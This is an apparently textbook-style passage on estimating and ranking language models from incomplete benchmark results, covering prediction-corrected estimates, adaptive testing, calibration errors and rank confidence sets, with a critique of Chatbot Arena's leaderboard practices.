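Suppose a model answered 100 random items out of 1,000 and scored 0.62. The scores that matrix completion predicts for it average 0.70 on those 100 items and 0.66 on all 1,000, so they average 0.656 on the 900 it didn't answer.

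| Method | Calculation | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the answered items | 62 / 100 | 0.62 | 0.049 |
| Fill in the blanks | (62 + 590) / 1,000 | 0.652 | 0.015, if all 1,000 cells count as responses |
| Correct the predictions | 0.66 + (0.62 − 0.70) | 0.58 | 0.040, if predictions and responses correlate at 0.6 |

Filling in the missing results with predictions raises the score above 0.62, even though the model did worse than predicted on the items it answered. The corrected estimate is below 0.62 because the predictions were higher on the 100 sampled items than on the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to be 0.04 easier than average for this model.

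Averaging the answered items is also unbiased here, because the sample was random. The correction is useful because it reduces the standard error, and better predictions reduce it more. With a tenth of the items answered, an interval 30% narrower would require a correlation of about 0.75 between predictions and responses. To guard against poor predictions, Fisch and colleagues multiply them by a weight w, so the estimate becomes 0.62 − w(0.70 − 0.66). They calculate w from how closely the predictions track the responses. If the predictions are useless, w is near zero and the estimate is close to the plain average. With enough data, the interval should never be wider than the plain average's.

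### Shared items narrow a difference

The variance of a difference between two models i and j is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. With w = 1, CollabEval's covariance is

k Cov(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) + (k − 1/N) [Cov(Ŷᵢ, Ŷⱼ) − Cov(Ŷᵢ, Sⱼ) − Cov(Sᵢ, Ŷⱼ)]

where S stands for responses, Ŷ for predictions and N for the number of items. The factor k is the number of items both models answered, divided by the product of the numbers each one answered. If two models each answer 100 of 1,000 items, picked separately at random, they share about ten, so k is 0.001. If they answer the same 100, k is 0.01. The models' shared surprises, such as a badly worded item that both get wrong, then largely cancel out.

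The next table continues the example with two models that both score about 0.62. It assumes that their responses correlate at 0.5, that predictions correlate with responses at 0.6, and that the two models' prediction errors correlate with each other at 0.3 and are unrelated to the predictions.

| Standard error of the difference | Separate random samples | Same random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averages | 6.7 points | 4.9 points |
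| Corrected predictions | 5.4 points | 4.6 points |

Giving both models the same items helps more than completing the table, and it requires no statistics beyond subtraction. Doing both is best.

Fisch and colleagues tested CollabEval on five benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, question answering, translation and software repair. When target models had answered only a small share of the items, CollabEval's intervals for a single model were on average over 20% narrower than those from plain averages. Its intervals for the difference between two target models were over 30% narrower, but this comparison was between corrected estimates on shared items and plain averages on separate samples. The 30% therefore includes the gain from sharing items, which accounts for most of the fall from 6.7 to 4.6 in the table above.

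The 90% intervals also contained the true value close to 90% of the time. Intervals from filling in the missing values did not, and the filled-in estimates were sometimes less accurate than plain averages.

The correction works with any method of prediction, including a 2PL. With half of the items answered, a 2PL narrowed the intervals by 1.7% on MMLU and 5.9% on SWE-bench, while the default low-rank method narrowed them by more than 10% on both. The low-rank method's results on the five benchmarks improved steadily as the number of factors rose from 1 to its maximum of 16. Individual items evidently differ in ways that disappear in the benchmark averages BenchPress uses. The comparison puts the 2PL at a slight disadvantage, though, because the SWE-bench data had only 12 systems, too few to estimate discriminations well.

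### The sample has to be random

CollabEval requires evaluators to ignore the items' content when choosing which ones a target model answers. Otherwise, the errors on the answered items don't fairly represent the errors on the others.

For example, a benchmark might have 500 easy items and 500 hard ones. A model would solve 80% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones, so its true score is 60%. The predicted rates are 90% and 30%, which also average 60%. Over random samples of items, the errors of −10 and +10 points cancel out on average, and the corrected estimate is right. If the model answers only easy items, the correction subtracts 10 points from every prediction and the estimate is 50%.

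Older models on LiveCodeBench don't meet this condition because they answered only the older problems. The condition also fails when a developer chooses which items to report, or when a model's items are chosen adaptively for their difficulty. The formula for the interval also assumes that items are independent draws, so the interval would be too narrow if items were written from shared templates.

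### What filled-in cells do to a later analysis

Analysts sometimes fill in missing results because their software needs a complete table, then treat every cell as a response. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, ran 18 models on 61,498 prompts to test ways of choosing smaller benchmarks. They lacked 47,521 of the 1,106,964 results, partly because some models had become unavailable. They filled most of these gaps with a neural network's predictions, but for the models set aside for testing they used each model's own average. They then treated the completed table as the truth when judging each smaller benchmark.

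Only 4.3% of the cells were empty, so the effect on the overall results was probably small. But the effect on a single model could have been larger if the gaps were concentrated in its row. If all the gaps had belonged to one model, they would have covered 77% of its row.

The first problem with counting predictions as responses is that it understates uncertainty. In the earlier example, counting 900 predictions as responses cut the standard error from 0.049 to 0.015. The resulting 95% interval, 0.622 to 0.682, excludes the model's actual score of 0.62. The same happens to item difficulties. Under the Rasch model, the estimated difficulty of an item that 12 of 30 models have answered has a standard error of about 0.65. Filling in the other 18 cells would reduce the calculated standard error to 0.41, even though no more models have attempted the item.

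Matrix completion can also pull the estimates for models with few responses toward those of similar models. Suppose that a new model has refused five of the ten harmful requests it received, while the models most like it refuse 90%. A completion program might predict a rate between the two, such as 75%, for another 90 requests. Counting these predictions as responses would give a refusal rate of about 72%, with an interval from 64% to 81%. The ten real responses support a much wider interval, from roughly 19% to 81%, and don't rule out a rate of 50%.

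No completion method can predict a behaviour that appears nowhere in the table. If every cautious model so far refuses harmful requests in all languages, the method will predict high refusal rates in other languages for a new model that refuses them in English. The purpose of testing the model in those languages is to find out whether it refuses there too.

The completed table can also seem to confirm the assumptions used to fill it. If an analyst fills the gaps with a rank-2 method and then runs a factor analysis, two factors will dominate partly because the filled-in values were built from two factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos interpreted their two factors from a completed table, but they checked the first one against the original scores alone and found that 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with it.

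### Planning, screening and ranking

Predictions are most useful for deciding what to run. A laboratory with dozens of versions of a model can't practically run every benchmark on each one, and a median error of 4.6 points is small enough to set aside versions predicted to score 20 points below the best. Predictions can also flag results that need checking. If BenchPress predicts 60% and the developer reports 85%, the cause might be leaked test questions, a different scaffold or a real strength, and an independent run would help distinguish between them.

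Screening for danger needs more caution. If a laboratory restricts models that score above 50% on a test of hazardous skills, a prediction of 48% is a clear reason to run the test. A prediction of 20% is a reason to test the model later, but not to skip the test, since predictions are least reliable for models unlike any in the existing data.

There is a strong case against filling in empty cells to rank models. An item response model can place models with different missing cells on a common scale because its likelihood uses only the observed cells. Adding predictions to that analysis adds assumptions but no evidence. If a leaderboard counted predicted scores, developers would also have an incentive to skip any benchmark on which they expected their model to score below the prediction.

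CollabEval's estimates are an exception if the items were a random sample, because real responses correct the predictions and the interval reflects how few real responses there are. A leaderboard can show other predictions in a separate column, each with its own interval, and exclude them from the data used to calculate positions and ranks.

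## Choose which items to run next

Predictions can't replace missing responses, so an evaluator who wants a more precise estimate of a model's position on the scale has to run more items. Running all of them is often too expensive, and many would add little information. Adaptive item selection, which psychometricians call computerized adaptive testing, uses the model's responses so far to choose the items that will most reduce the uncertainty about its position.

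### The adaptive loop

An item's information about a model's position is a²P(1 − P). A standard error of 0.3 takes 1/0.3², or 11.1 units. For a model at θ = 0, the number of items needed depends heavily on which ones they are:

| Item | Chance of a 1 | Information | Items of this kind for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 12 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 45 |
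| a = 2, b = 2 | 2% | 0.07 | 158 |

The last item discriminates as sharply as the first, but it is so hard for this model that a failure is almost certain. The evaluator doesn't know the model's position beforehand, so the test has to find it along the way:

1. Start from a provisional position, usually 0, and choose an item of about that difficulty.
2. Run the item and update the position using all the responses so far.
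3. Calculate the information of every unused item at the new position and choose the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies.

Suppose every item has a = 2, there are several at each half unit of difficulty, and the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model that solves the first two items and fails the third produces this sequence:

| Item's difficulty | Response | Updated position | Standard error, with the prior |
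|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The next item would have difficulty 0.5. If the scale measured how readily models refuse requests, the same loop would give a cautious model increasingly borderline requests and a permissive model increasingly flagrant ones.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ATLAS. After the first item, ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative ones, so that tests don't all depend on the same few items.

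The loop also works for scores between 0 and 1, such as a grader's rating of a summary. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) treats each score as a draw from a bell curve whose mean is the Rasch chance P and whose variance is kP(1 − P), where k measures how noisy the scores are. An item's information is then approximately P(1 − P)/k. With k = 0.1, typical of the paper's data, a well-matched item gives 2.5 units, ten times as much as a right-or-wrong item under the Rasch model.

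### Decide when to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to run a fixed number of items, which makes the amount of computation predictable. According to Li and colleagues, Fluid Benchmarking, a 2025 method for evaluating models during pretraining, works this way. ATLAS instead stops when the standard error reaches a target, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500. The minimum guards against stopping after a few lucky answers, and the maximum limits the computation for models that the items fit badly.

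Two models can each meet a target standard error and still be too close to rank clearly. If each has a standard error of 0.3, the standard error of their difference is 0.42, and they need to be 0.83 units apart for a 95% interval for the difference to exclude zero. If they are three units apart, much less testing would have been enough to rank them.

Balkır and colleagues therefore stop when every model is clearly separated from its neighbours in the ranking, or when the budget runs out. Until then, the program looks for neighbouring pairs whose order is uncertain. Among the models in those pairs, it tests the one with the largest value of

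SE² / [(n + 1) × cost per item]

where n is the number of items the model has already answered. This favours models that are uncertain, little tested and cheap to run. Compared with giving every model as many items as the most-tested one received, it used 32% fewer items and cost 39% less. Rankings became slightly less accurate. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, fell from 0.78 to 0.75.

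Checking for a clear difference after every response makes it more likely that an evaluator will find a difference that isn't real. If two models are equally good, a single test at the 5% level will wrongly separate them 5% of the time, but ten evenly spaced checks will do so about 19% of the time. This didn't visibly harm the results of Balkır and colleagues, where 99% of the pairs that the program classified as clearly separated were in the right order. But the program was cautious, and classified 51% of pairs as tied when only 26% were tied on the full data. An evaluator who plans to check often should use a stricter threshold or a method designed for repeated checks.

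### What an adaptive test does to the matrix

Adaptive testing leaves most cells empty by design. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 5,600 items, ATLAS used an average of 41 items per model, or 0.7%. The program chose items using only recorded responses, so the other responses are missing at random, and the likelihood can be computed without modelling why they are missing. Mislevy and Wu analysed this case. The same holds when the program chooses at random among the five best items.

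The missing responses stay ignorable only if the analyst keeps every response that influenced the choice of items, including the first few, and nobody skips an item after hearing informally that the model fails it.

Raw averages lose their meaning when each AI model is given the items that are most informative about it. Under the Rasch model, these are the items it has an even chance of solving, so AI models with abilities of 0 and 2 would both score about 50% if there were enough items at each level. The refusal rates of a cautious and a permissive model would also converge.

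In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), two models swapped order between a full bank of 2,815 medical questions and their adaptive tests. Qwen2.5-72B scored 73% on the full bank and the weaker Qwen2.5-14B scored 64%, but on the adaptive tests they scored 56% and 72%. Chance contributed to the reversal, since the adaptive tests had only 32 and 25 items. The strongest model, o1, scored about 90% on both the bank and its adaptive test because the bank had too few hard questions to lower its adaptive score.

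Two adaptive tests may also have few items in common. In ATLAS, the overlap was between 11% and 23%, so two models with 50 items each would share about 6 to 12. Comparing them then depends mainly on the calibrated difficulties, and the quirks of individual items mostly don't cancel out. If strong models see only hard items and weak models only easy ones, models of middling ability have to link the two groups. Adaptive tests do produce a mix of successes and failures, which helps the links run both ways.

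### How much the choice of items saves

Reports of adaptive testing usually compare its length with that of the full benchmark. This exaggerates the benefit of choosing items adaptively, because a test of randomly chosen items can also be much shorter than the full benchmark. In a simulation with the medical bank, Zheng and colleagues needed an average of 58 items chosen adaptively, or 89 chosen at random, to reach a standard error of 0.316. Random selection therefore shortened the test by 97%, and adaptive selection shortened it by 98%. The 35% reduction from 89 items to 58 is a fairer measure of what adaptive selection adds.

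The results for ATLAS are similar. After converting positions back into accuracy, Li and colleagues compared its estimates with scores on the full benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Adaptive items, average | Typical error, adaptive | Typical error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

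The adaptive tests were about as accurate as random tests up to twice their length. They were better at estimating models' positions on the scale, with an average error on HellaSwag of 0.157 units, compared with 0.240 for random items.

The studies differ in what they try to recover. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, predict scores on tasks that the new model has never attempted. Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, select questions about images for ranking vision models. All of the studies below tested models that took no part in the calibration:

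| Study | Who supplied the calibration | Who took the short tests |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 90% of the selected leaderboard models | The other 10%, plus separate tests on an unseen family and on later releases |
| Balkır and colleagues | 17 models | 4 others, in five rounds, plus a separate test on unseen families |
| Zheng and colleagues | More than 40,000 medical students | 38 language models |
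| Krumdick and colleagues | 55 models | 10 others, in 20 random splits |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 75% of their models | The other 25%, in 20 random splits |
| Uebayashi and colleagues | All models but one | The remaining model, in 24 rounds |

In the safety tests, adaptive selection helped most when few items were run. With about ten items, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than with ten random items. The resulting ranks correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage shrank to between 4% and 21% with 25 items, and with 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. This is probably because the full score averages over every item, including those that fit the scale poorly, which adaptive tests avoid but random samples represent.

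Krumdick and colleagues used responses to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. Their statistical model gives each AI model a general position plus three more specific ones. At each step, they choose the item that should most reduce the uncertainty of predictions for the target tasks. After 16 items, the average error on 112 unseen tasks was under 7 percentage points. After 128 items, it was still about 5 to 6 points, which is too large to rank models that are close together. This approach beat the one used in Fluid Benchmarking, which fits a standard 2PL and chooses the most informative item each time. The main analysis left out reasoning models, but a preliminary check suggests that the results extend to them.

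Items also differ greatly in how much they cost to run. In the same study, one kind of question about faulty tables cost 60 times as much to run on GPT-4o as a question about world religions. Choosing items by their information per expected token cut the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing items only for their low token count didn't work, because many of those items provided little information.

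Zheng and colleagues report that adaptive tests averaging 37 items ranked all 38 models exactly as the full bank did, which is hard to reconcile with a standard error of about 0.3. Six of the models had full-bank positions between 0.93 and 0.99, so the short tests should have ordered them almost at random, with less than a 1% chance of matching the full-bank order. The adaptive tests spread these six models from 0.66 to 1.03 but kept them in the same order. Until someone reproduces the ranking, it is weaker evidence than the test lengths.

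These savings don't account for the work of calibration. Balkır and colleagues estimate that the savings outweigh the work of running all the calibration models on a dataset only after about 70 later evaluations. Adaptive testing is much more attractive when the analyst can reuse item-level responses from an existing leaderboard.

### Calibrate from a tenth of the table

Calibration doesn't always require a full table. Uebayashi and colleagues fitted their item response model to 10% of the model–question pairs from MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. They then chose questions for a model left out of the calibration. With 3% of the questions, the rank correlation with the ranking from all questions exceeded 0.84, about what the other methods reached with half of them. By their count, the whole procedure required 13% of a full evaluation.

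The set-up favoured a method that can detect bad questions, because Uebayashi and colleagues had added 900 spoiled questions to the 900 real ones. They made these by swapping images, texts or answer options between questions. Their statistical model separates how much a question depends on the image, on the text and on both together, so it can avoid many of the spoiled questions. They also fitted the model to responses given with the image or text removed, so testing one AI model on one question can involve up to four runs.

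They report results with the sparse calibration only for MMMU. On a separate dataset of yes-or-no judgements about images, with the usual fuller calibration, their method ranked models less accurately than the simpler alternatives. They suspect that the dataset contains many poor questions. Avoiding those questions would move their ranking away from the official one, which counts them.

### Calibration errors matter more in a short test

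Adaptive tests are short because they rely on the calibrated difficulties and discriminations, so errors in those values affect the result more. Suppose a test has 12 items, each with discrimination a = 2 and difficulty equal to the model's position. If three of them have leaked into the model's training data and it always solves them, its estimated position rises by roughly 0.25 units. In a test of 1,000 items, three leaked items would raise it by only 0.003.

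Item parameters from older models can go out of date when items leak or when new training methods make some kinds of item easier than others. Li and colleagues tested this on ARC, a set of science questions, by calibrating on models released before May 2024 and testing later ones. The average error in position was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. When they held out the whole Mixtral family, the error was only 0.091. These results are moderately encouraging for models released soon after the calibration, but they don't cover a gap of two years. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 papers on shorter benchmarks in *Are We Testing Too Much?* and warn that random sampling can be competitive when new models differ greatly from the old ones.

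Selecting for information also favours items whose discrimination looks high by chance. Suppose that items with an apparent discrimination of 2 really have 1.4, a loss similar to those in the split-half test on safety benchmarks. After 12 matched items, the calculated standard error would be 0.29, but the true value would be about 0.41. Bringing the true value down to 0.3 would take 23 items, so the stopping rule would end the test after about half the items it needs.

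On some benchmarks, the errors in ATLAS were larger than its target standard error implies. With a target of 0.1, normally distributed errors should average about 0.08 in absolute size. The average was 0.064 on TruthfulQA, but 0.155 on WinoGrande and 0.157 on HellaSwag. Part of the excess could come from discrimination estimates that were too high by chance, a second trait that affects the answers, or models that reached the item limit before the target standard error. An evaluator can measure the discrepancy on held-out models and widen the reported intervals to match.

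With very few models to calibrate on, choosing the most informative items can be worse than choosing at random. Uebayashi and colleagues also used an ordinary 2PL to select 10% of the questions from the version of MMMU with spoiled questions. The selected questions gave a rank correlation of 0.50, against 0.77 for a random 10%, and included slightly more spoiled questions than the random set.

One remedy is to give every item the same discrimination, as Balkır and colleagues did, so that the program selects items by difficulty alone. They compared this method with a fixed set of the items that had discriminated best in the calibration. On three models from unseen families, the fixed set ranked the models perfectly on five of nine measures but roughly reversed their order on the two from TruthfulQA, with τ at −0.27 and −0.33. Nothing in the fixed set's results indicated this failure. The adaptive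 method reached 0.57 and 0.87 on those two measures. These numbers are rough because three models make only three pairs.

A bank may have few items hard enough for the strongest models. In the medical bank, the hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, while the best models had abilities above 2. Models near the middle of the scale needed about 23 items, each giving nearly half a unit of information. The top three models needed about 70 items, each giving roughly 0.15 units.

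Preparing the bank can make this shortage worse. Calibration usually removes items on which every model got the same score, including those that all of them failed. Some of those failed items are broken, but others are suitable for the next generation of models. The evaluator does better to check their answer keys and keep the sound ones in reserve. When a new model solves some of them, the evaluator can run them on several strong models and calibrate them.

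### Give every model some of the same items

A shared anchor set protects against several of these problems. Each model answers the same anchor items first, and the program then chooses the rest adaptively. Suppose the anchors are 20 items with a = 1, spread evenly between difficulties of −2 and 2. For a model at 0, they provide about 3.7 of the 11.1 units of information needed for a standard error of 0.3, and eight well-matched items with a = 2 provide the rest. The test then has 28 items instead of the 12 it would need without anchors.

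The 16 extra items allow a direct comparison between any two models and a check on whether difficulties have changed since the calibration. If the evaluator draws the anchors at random within each subject and difficulty level, a model's average on them, weighted to match the full benchmark, is also an unbiased estimate of its full score. Adaptively chosen items can't provide such an estimate. The anchors need some protection, because developers could train on items they know every model will take. Replacing a few anchors at a time keeps the old and new sets linked.

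Quotas by subject are useful for the adaptive part. Without them, the program may give one model mostly mathematics items and another mostly coding items because those items have the highest discrimination.

Choosing items one at a time slows the evaluation because each choice has to wait for the previous response. Running items in small batches reduces the delay. Ling and colleagues recommend keeping a complete log of each test, because models receive different items and nobody can reproduce a result without knowing which items a model received and in what order.

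### Choose items to settle a comparison

If the aim is to compare two particular models, the most informative item for each one isn't always the best choice. In the running example, where A took mostly easy items and B mostly hard ones, B's lead of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.369 once the uncertain gap in difficulty is included. Here are three ways to spend another 100 responses:

| New responses | Standard error, difficulties known | Standard error, gap uncertain |
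|---|---|---|
| 50 for each model, in its existing mix | 0.254 | 0.323 |
| The same 50 items for both, with b = 0.25 | 0.246 | 0.278 |
| 50 hard items for A and 50 easy ones for B | 0.261 | 0.266 |

Items with a difficulty of 0.25, halfway between the two models, give the most information about their positions. But giving each model the kind of item it lacks does better once the uncertainty in the gap is included, because it makes the two models' mixes of items more alike. The table keeps the standard error of the gap at 0.3, but in practice A's and B's new answers would also help to measure the gap, which would improve the last option further.

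None of these options quite separates the models if B's lead stays at 0.5. With 50 hard items for A and 50 easy ones for B, the 95% interval would run from −0.02 to 1.02, which just includes zero. A few more responses would narrow the interval enough to exclude zero if the lead stayed the same.

The same approach can strengthen a weak link between groups. In LiveCodeBench, old and new problems are linked only through newer models, which may have seen the old problems in training. Running some older models on the newest problems would add a link that doesn't depend on the newer models. The older models have already answered hundreds of earlier problems, so most of the uncertainty would come from their answers to the new ones. If each new response gives 0.197 units of information, about 57 responses would measure the difficulty gap between old and new problems with a standard error of 0.3.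 For each older model, the analyst should use only earlier problems that appeared after its training data ended, because it may have seen the others in training.

As with other bridging models, using many is better than using few. With a standard deviation of 0.4 between models, as before, taking all 57 responses from two models would raise the standard error to 0.41, while spreading them across ten models, at about six problems each, would raise it only to 0.33.

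## Rank the models and report the limits

A model's rank depends on every other model's position on the scale as well as its own. Ranking a model third implies that two models are better and the rest are worse. Any of those comparisons can be wrong, so the risk of an error somewhere in the ranking grows with the number of models.

### Turn positions into ranges of ranks

Suppose models X, Y and Z have positions of 0.0, 0.3 and 0.9, each with an independent standard error of 0.2. The difference between any two has a standard error of 0.283, so a single 95% test requires a gap of 1.96 × 0.283, or 0.55. Z's lead of 0.6 over Y passes that test.

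But ranking three models takes three comparisons. If the models were equally good, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one test would wrongly separate a pair. With 20 equally good models, there are 190 pairs and the chance is about 90%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. For three comparisons, this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.39 and the required gap to 0.68.

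| Pair | Gap | Passes a single test (0.55) | Passes the adjusted test (0.68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z over X | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Z over Y | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Y over X | 0.3 | No | No |

A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that clearly beat it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number it clearly beats. Z could therefore rank 1–2, Y 1–3 and X 2–3. Without the adjustment, only Z could have ranked first.

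The economists and statisticians Magne Mogstad, Joseph Romano, Azeem Shaikh and Daniel Wilhelm developed a general version of this method, called confidence sets for ranks. A marginal set has a 95% chance of containing one model's true rank, while simultaneous sets have a 95% chance of containing every model's true rank at once and so must be wider. With 20 models and the same standard errors, a Bonferroni-adjusted marginal set requires a gap of 0.85 and simultaneous sets require 1.03. The marginal set is valid only for a model the reader picked before seeing the results, so a claim about whichever model came top requires the simultaneous sets.

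Mogstad and colleagues applied the method to a ranking of places in the United States by how far children rise above their parents' incomes. The ranks of the 50 most populous areas were fairly precise, but ranks for smaller places were much less informative. Leaderboards are likely to have the same problem when many of their models have answered few items.

Ranking the models in each bootstrap resample and reporting the middle 95% of each model's ranks can fail when models are nearly tied. The worst of 20 almost equal models may come top by luck, and its resampled ranks will then cluster near the top, far from its true rank of 20.

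### Ranks from votes

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) ranks models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Rasch formula with an opponent's position in place of an item's difficulty. On the leaderboard's scale, a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning a vote, and a 50-point lead means a 57% chance. A model gains nothing from facing weak opponents, provided that the votes link all the models and one scale fits them.

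Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, questioned whether those conditions hold. They examined 2 million battles (Arena's term for comparisons) covering 243 models. Many of the authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

Their first criticism is that models are sampled unequally. In early 2025, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest daily rate for a model from the start-up Reka was 3.3%. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, this imbalance makes rarely shown models' scores less precise but doesn't bias them.

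More battles also give a developer more prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data taken from Arena battles. Their win rates against a Llama model were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, but their MMLU scores did not improve. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure gains on the live leaderboard. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but the experiment still suggests that access to the prompts helps.

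Retiring models can bias the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a retired model's score reflects an older mix of prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model before the mix of tasks changed produced a completely different ranking. The simulated models had extreme strengths and weaknesses, so the result doesn't show how large the bias is on the real leaderboard.

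Another of their simulations shows that sparse links between models can also distort the ranking. It doesn't establish that Arena's own battles had split into separate blocks. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, battles against retired models still count towards the other models' scores, which helps to preserve the links.

### Choosing which score to publish

The second charge is selective disclosure. Before releasing a model, a developer could test several private variants on Arena and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. They identified the developers by asking the anonymous models who had made them, so the count is approximate.

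Choosing the highest score favours lucky variants as well as good ones. If equally good variants all have the same standard error, the best score will on average be too high by 1.5 standard errors with ten variants, 1.9 with 20 and 2.2 with 50. After 3,000 votes against well-matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 would be about 14 points too high. Arena's estimate for 50 tests and 3,000 votes is about 11 points.

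Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from simulations, but their figures are inconsistent. They give about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that the gain depends on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose. The simulated variants also differed in quality, so part of the gain comes from releasing a better model, and only the part due to luck is bias. A rival that could submit only one variant would still be at a disadvantage, though Arena says that every developer may test several, subject to capacity.

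To test the effect on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that their confidence intervals overlap. The 17-point gap has a standard error of about 15, so it is consistent with chance. But a developer who submitted two copies with scores this uncertain and published the higher one would gain about 6 points on average from chance alone.

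New votes reduce the bias. If a score is 14 points too high after 3,000 private votes, adding 2,000 public votes to the same calculation lowers the expected error to about 8 points. Using only votes cast after the developer chose the variant would remove this selection bias.

### What Arena changed

In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. LMArena's policy of September 2025 extends the label to any model tested anonymously before release, but doesn't specify how many votes are enough. It also confirms that all developers may test several variants and promises a public list of retired models. Arena did not adopt the critics' main proposal, to publish every score, and still sends results for unreleased variants privately to the developer.

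The ranked model also has to be the one that people can use. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly released version.

Under the September policy, models with high or uncertain scores appeared more often. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a version published under the Arena name, describes sampling as "typically uniform", with some adjustments. According to both versions, reweighting the votes keeps scores unbiased however often each model appears.

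That claim is too broad. Reweighting can correct for how often particular pairs met, but it can't supply a retired model's results on today's prompts or undo the selection of a lucky variant. It also reduces precision. If a model has 900 battles against one opponent and 100 against another, weighting the two opponents equally makes the 1,000 battles only about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones.

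Since November 2025, the leaderboard has shown a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. Arena defines it as the best and worst rank the model could have, given all the models' confidence intervals. For X, Y and Z, checking whether ordinary 95% intervals overlap gives the same ranges as before. With equal standard errors of 0.2, two such intervals stop overlapping once the models' scores differ by 0.78, however many models are compared. That threshold is strict enough for about five models but too lenient for 20. A leaderboard that uses overlap therefore needs wider intervals as it adds models.

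### Rank models by task when votes are few

A model that is best overall may not be best at mathematics, but ranking models separately for each task leaves fewer votes for each comparison. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) uses 81,150 Arena votes on 30 models and ten kinds of task, an average of only about 19 votes for each pair of models on each task.

Their method estimates a table of positions with a row for each task and a column for each model. It assumes that three factors explain the table, so votes on one task can improve the estimates for related tasks. It then turns the positions into ranges of ranks:

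1. Estimate the gap between each pair of models on a task, correcting for error from the low-rank fit.
2. Draw a random number for each vote and multiply that vote's contribution to the error in every gap by it. Record the largest resulting error, measured in standard errors.
3. Repeat this many times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values replaces a fixed multiplier such as 2.39.
4. Find which models clearly beat each other, and count them as in the example with X, Y and Z.

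Using the same random number for every gap preserves the correlations between comparisons that share votes or models. The Bonferroni correction ignores those correlations, so it is stricter than necessary. For X, Y and Z, accounting for them would lower the required gap from 0.68 to 0.66.

A model can then be clearly in the top ten, clearly outside it or unresolved. Li and colleagues tried this for Gemini 2.5 Pro on all ten tasks, using different shares of the votes:

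| Share of votes used | Top-ten decisions resolved, shared factors | Resolved, separate fits | Average width in ranks, shared factors | Average width, separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 4% | 17.4 | 23.2 |
| 50% | 74% | 27% | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| 100% | 87% | 61% | 6.7 | 9.1 |

Sharing information helps most when votes are scarce. With half of the votes, separate fits were slightly better at identifying the top five models on each task, but the comparison favours them because the reference ranking also came from separate fits, using all the votes.

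The method's guarantees apply only if every pair of models has some chance of being compared on every task and those chances aren't too unequal. A pair doesn't meet this condition if one model was retired before the other was added. The study used only the 30 models with the most comparisons, so it doesn't show how well the method ranks rarely tested ones.

A range of ranks can be valid but too wide to be of much use. In a simulation with 50 models, 50 tasks and 16,000 comparisons, the ranges always contained the true rank but were about 37 ranks wide on average.

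### What to publish with a ranking

Readers can judge a ranking from an incomplete table only if they know how the evaluator filled, analysed and linked it. A report should include:

| Entry | Reason |
|---|---|
| Coverage and information for each model | A count of responses overstates precision when most items were far too easy or too hard for the model. |
| Number of items that each pair shares | The quirks of shared items largely cancel out. Other comparisons rely more on estimated difficulties. |
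| Reasons for empty cells | A random server fault mainly reduces precision, while withheld failures raise a model's position. |
| How the analyst fixed the scale, including any priors and the meaning of a 1 | A new origin can move every model, and a higher position may mean more refusals rather than better performance. |
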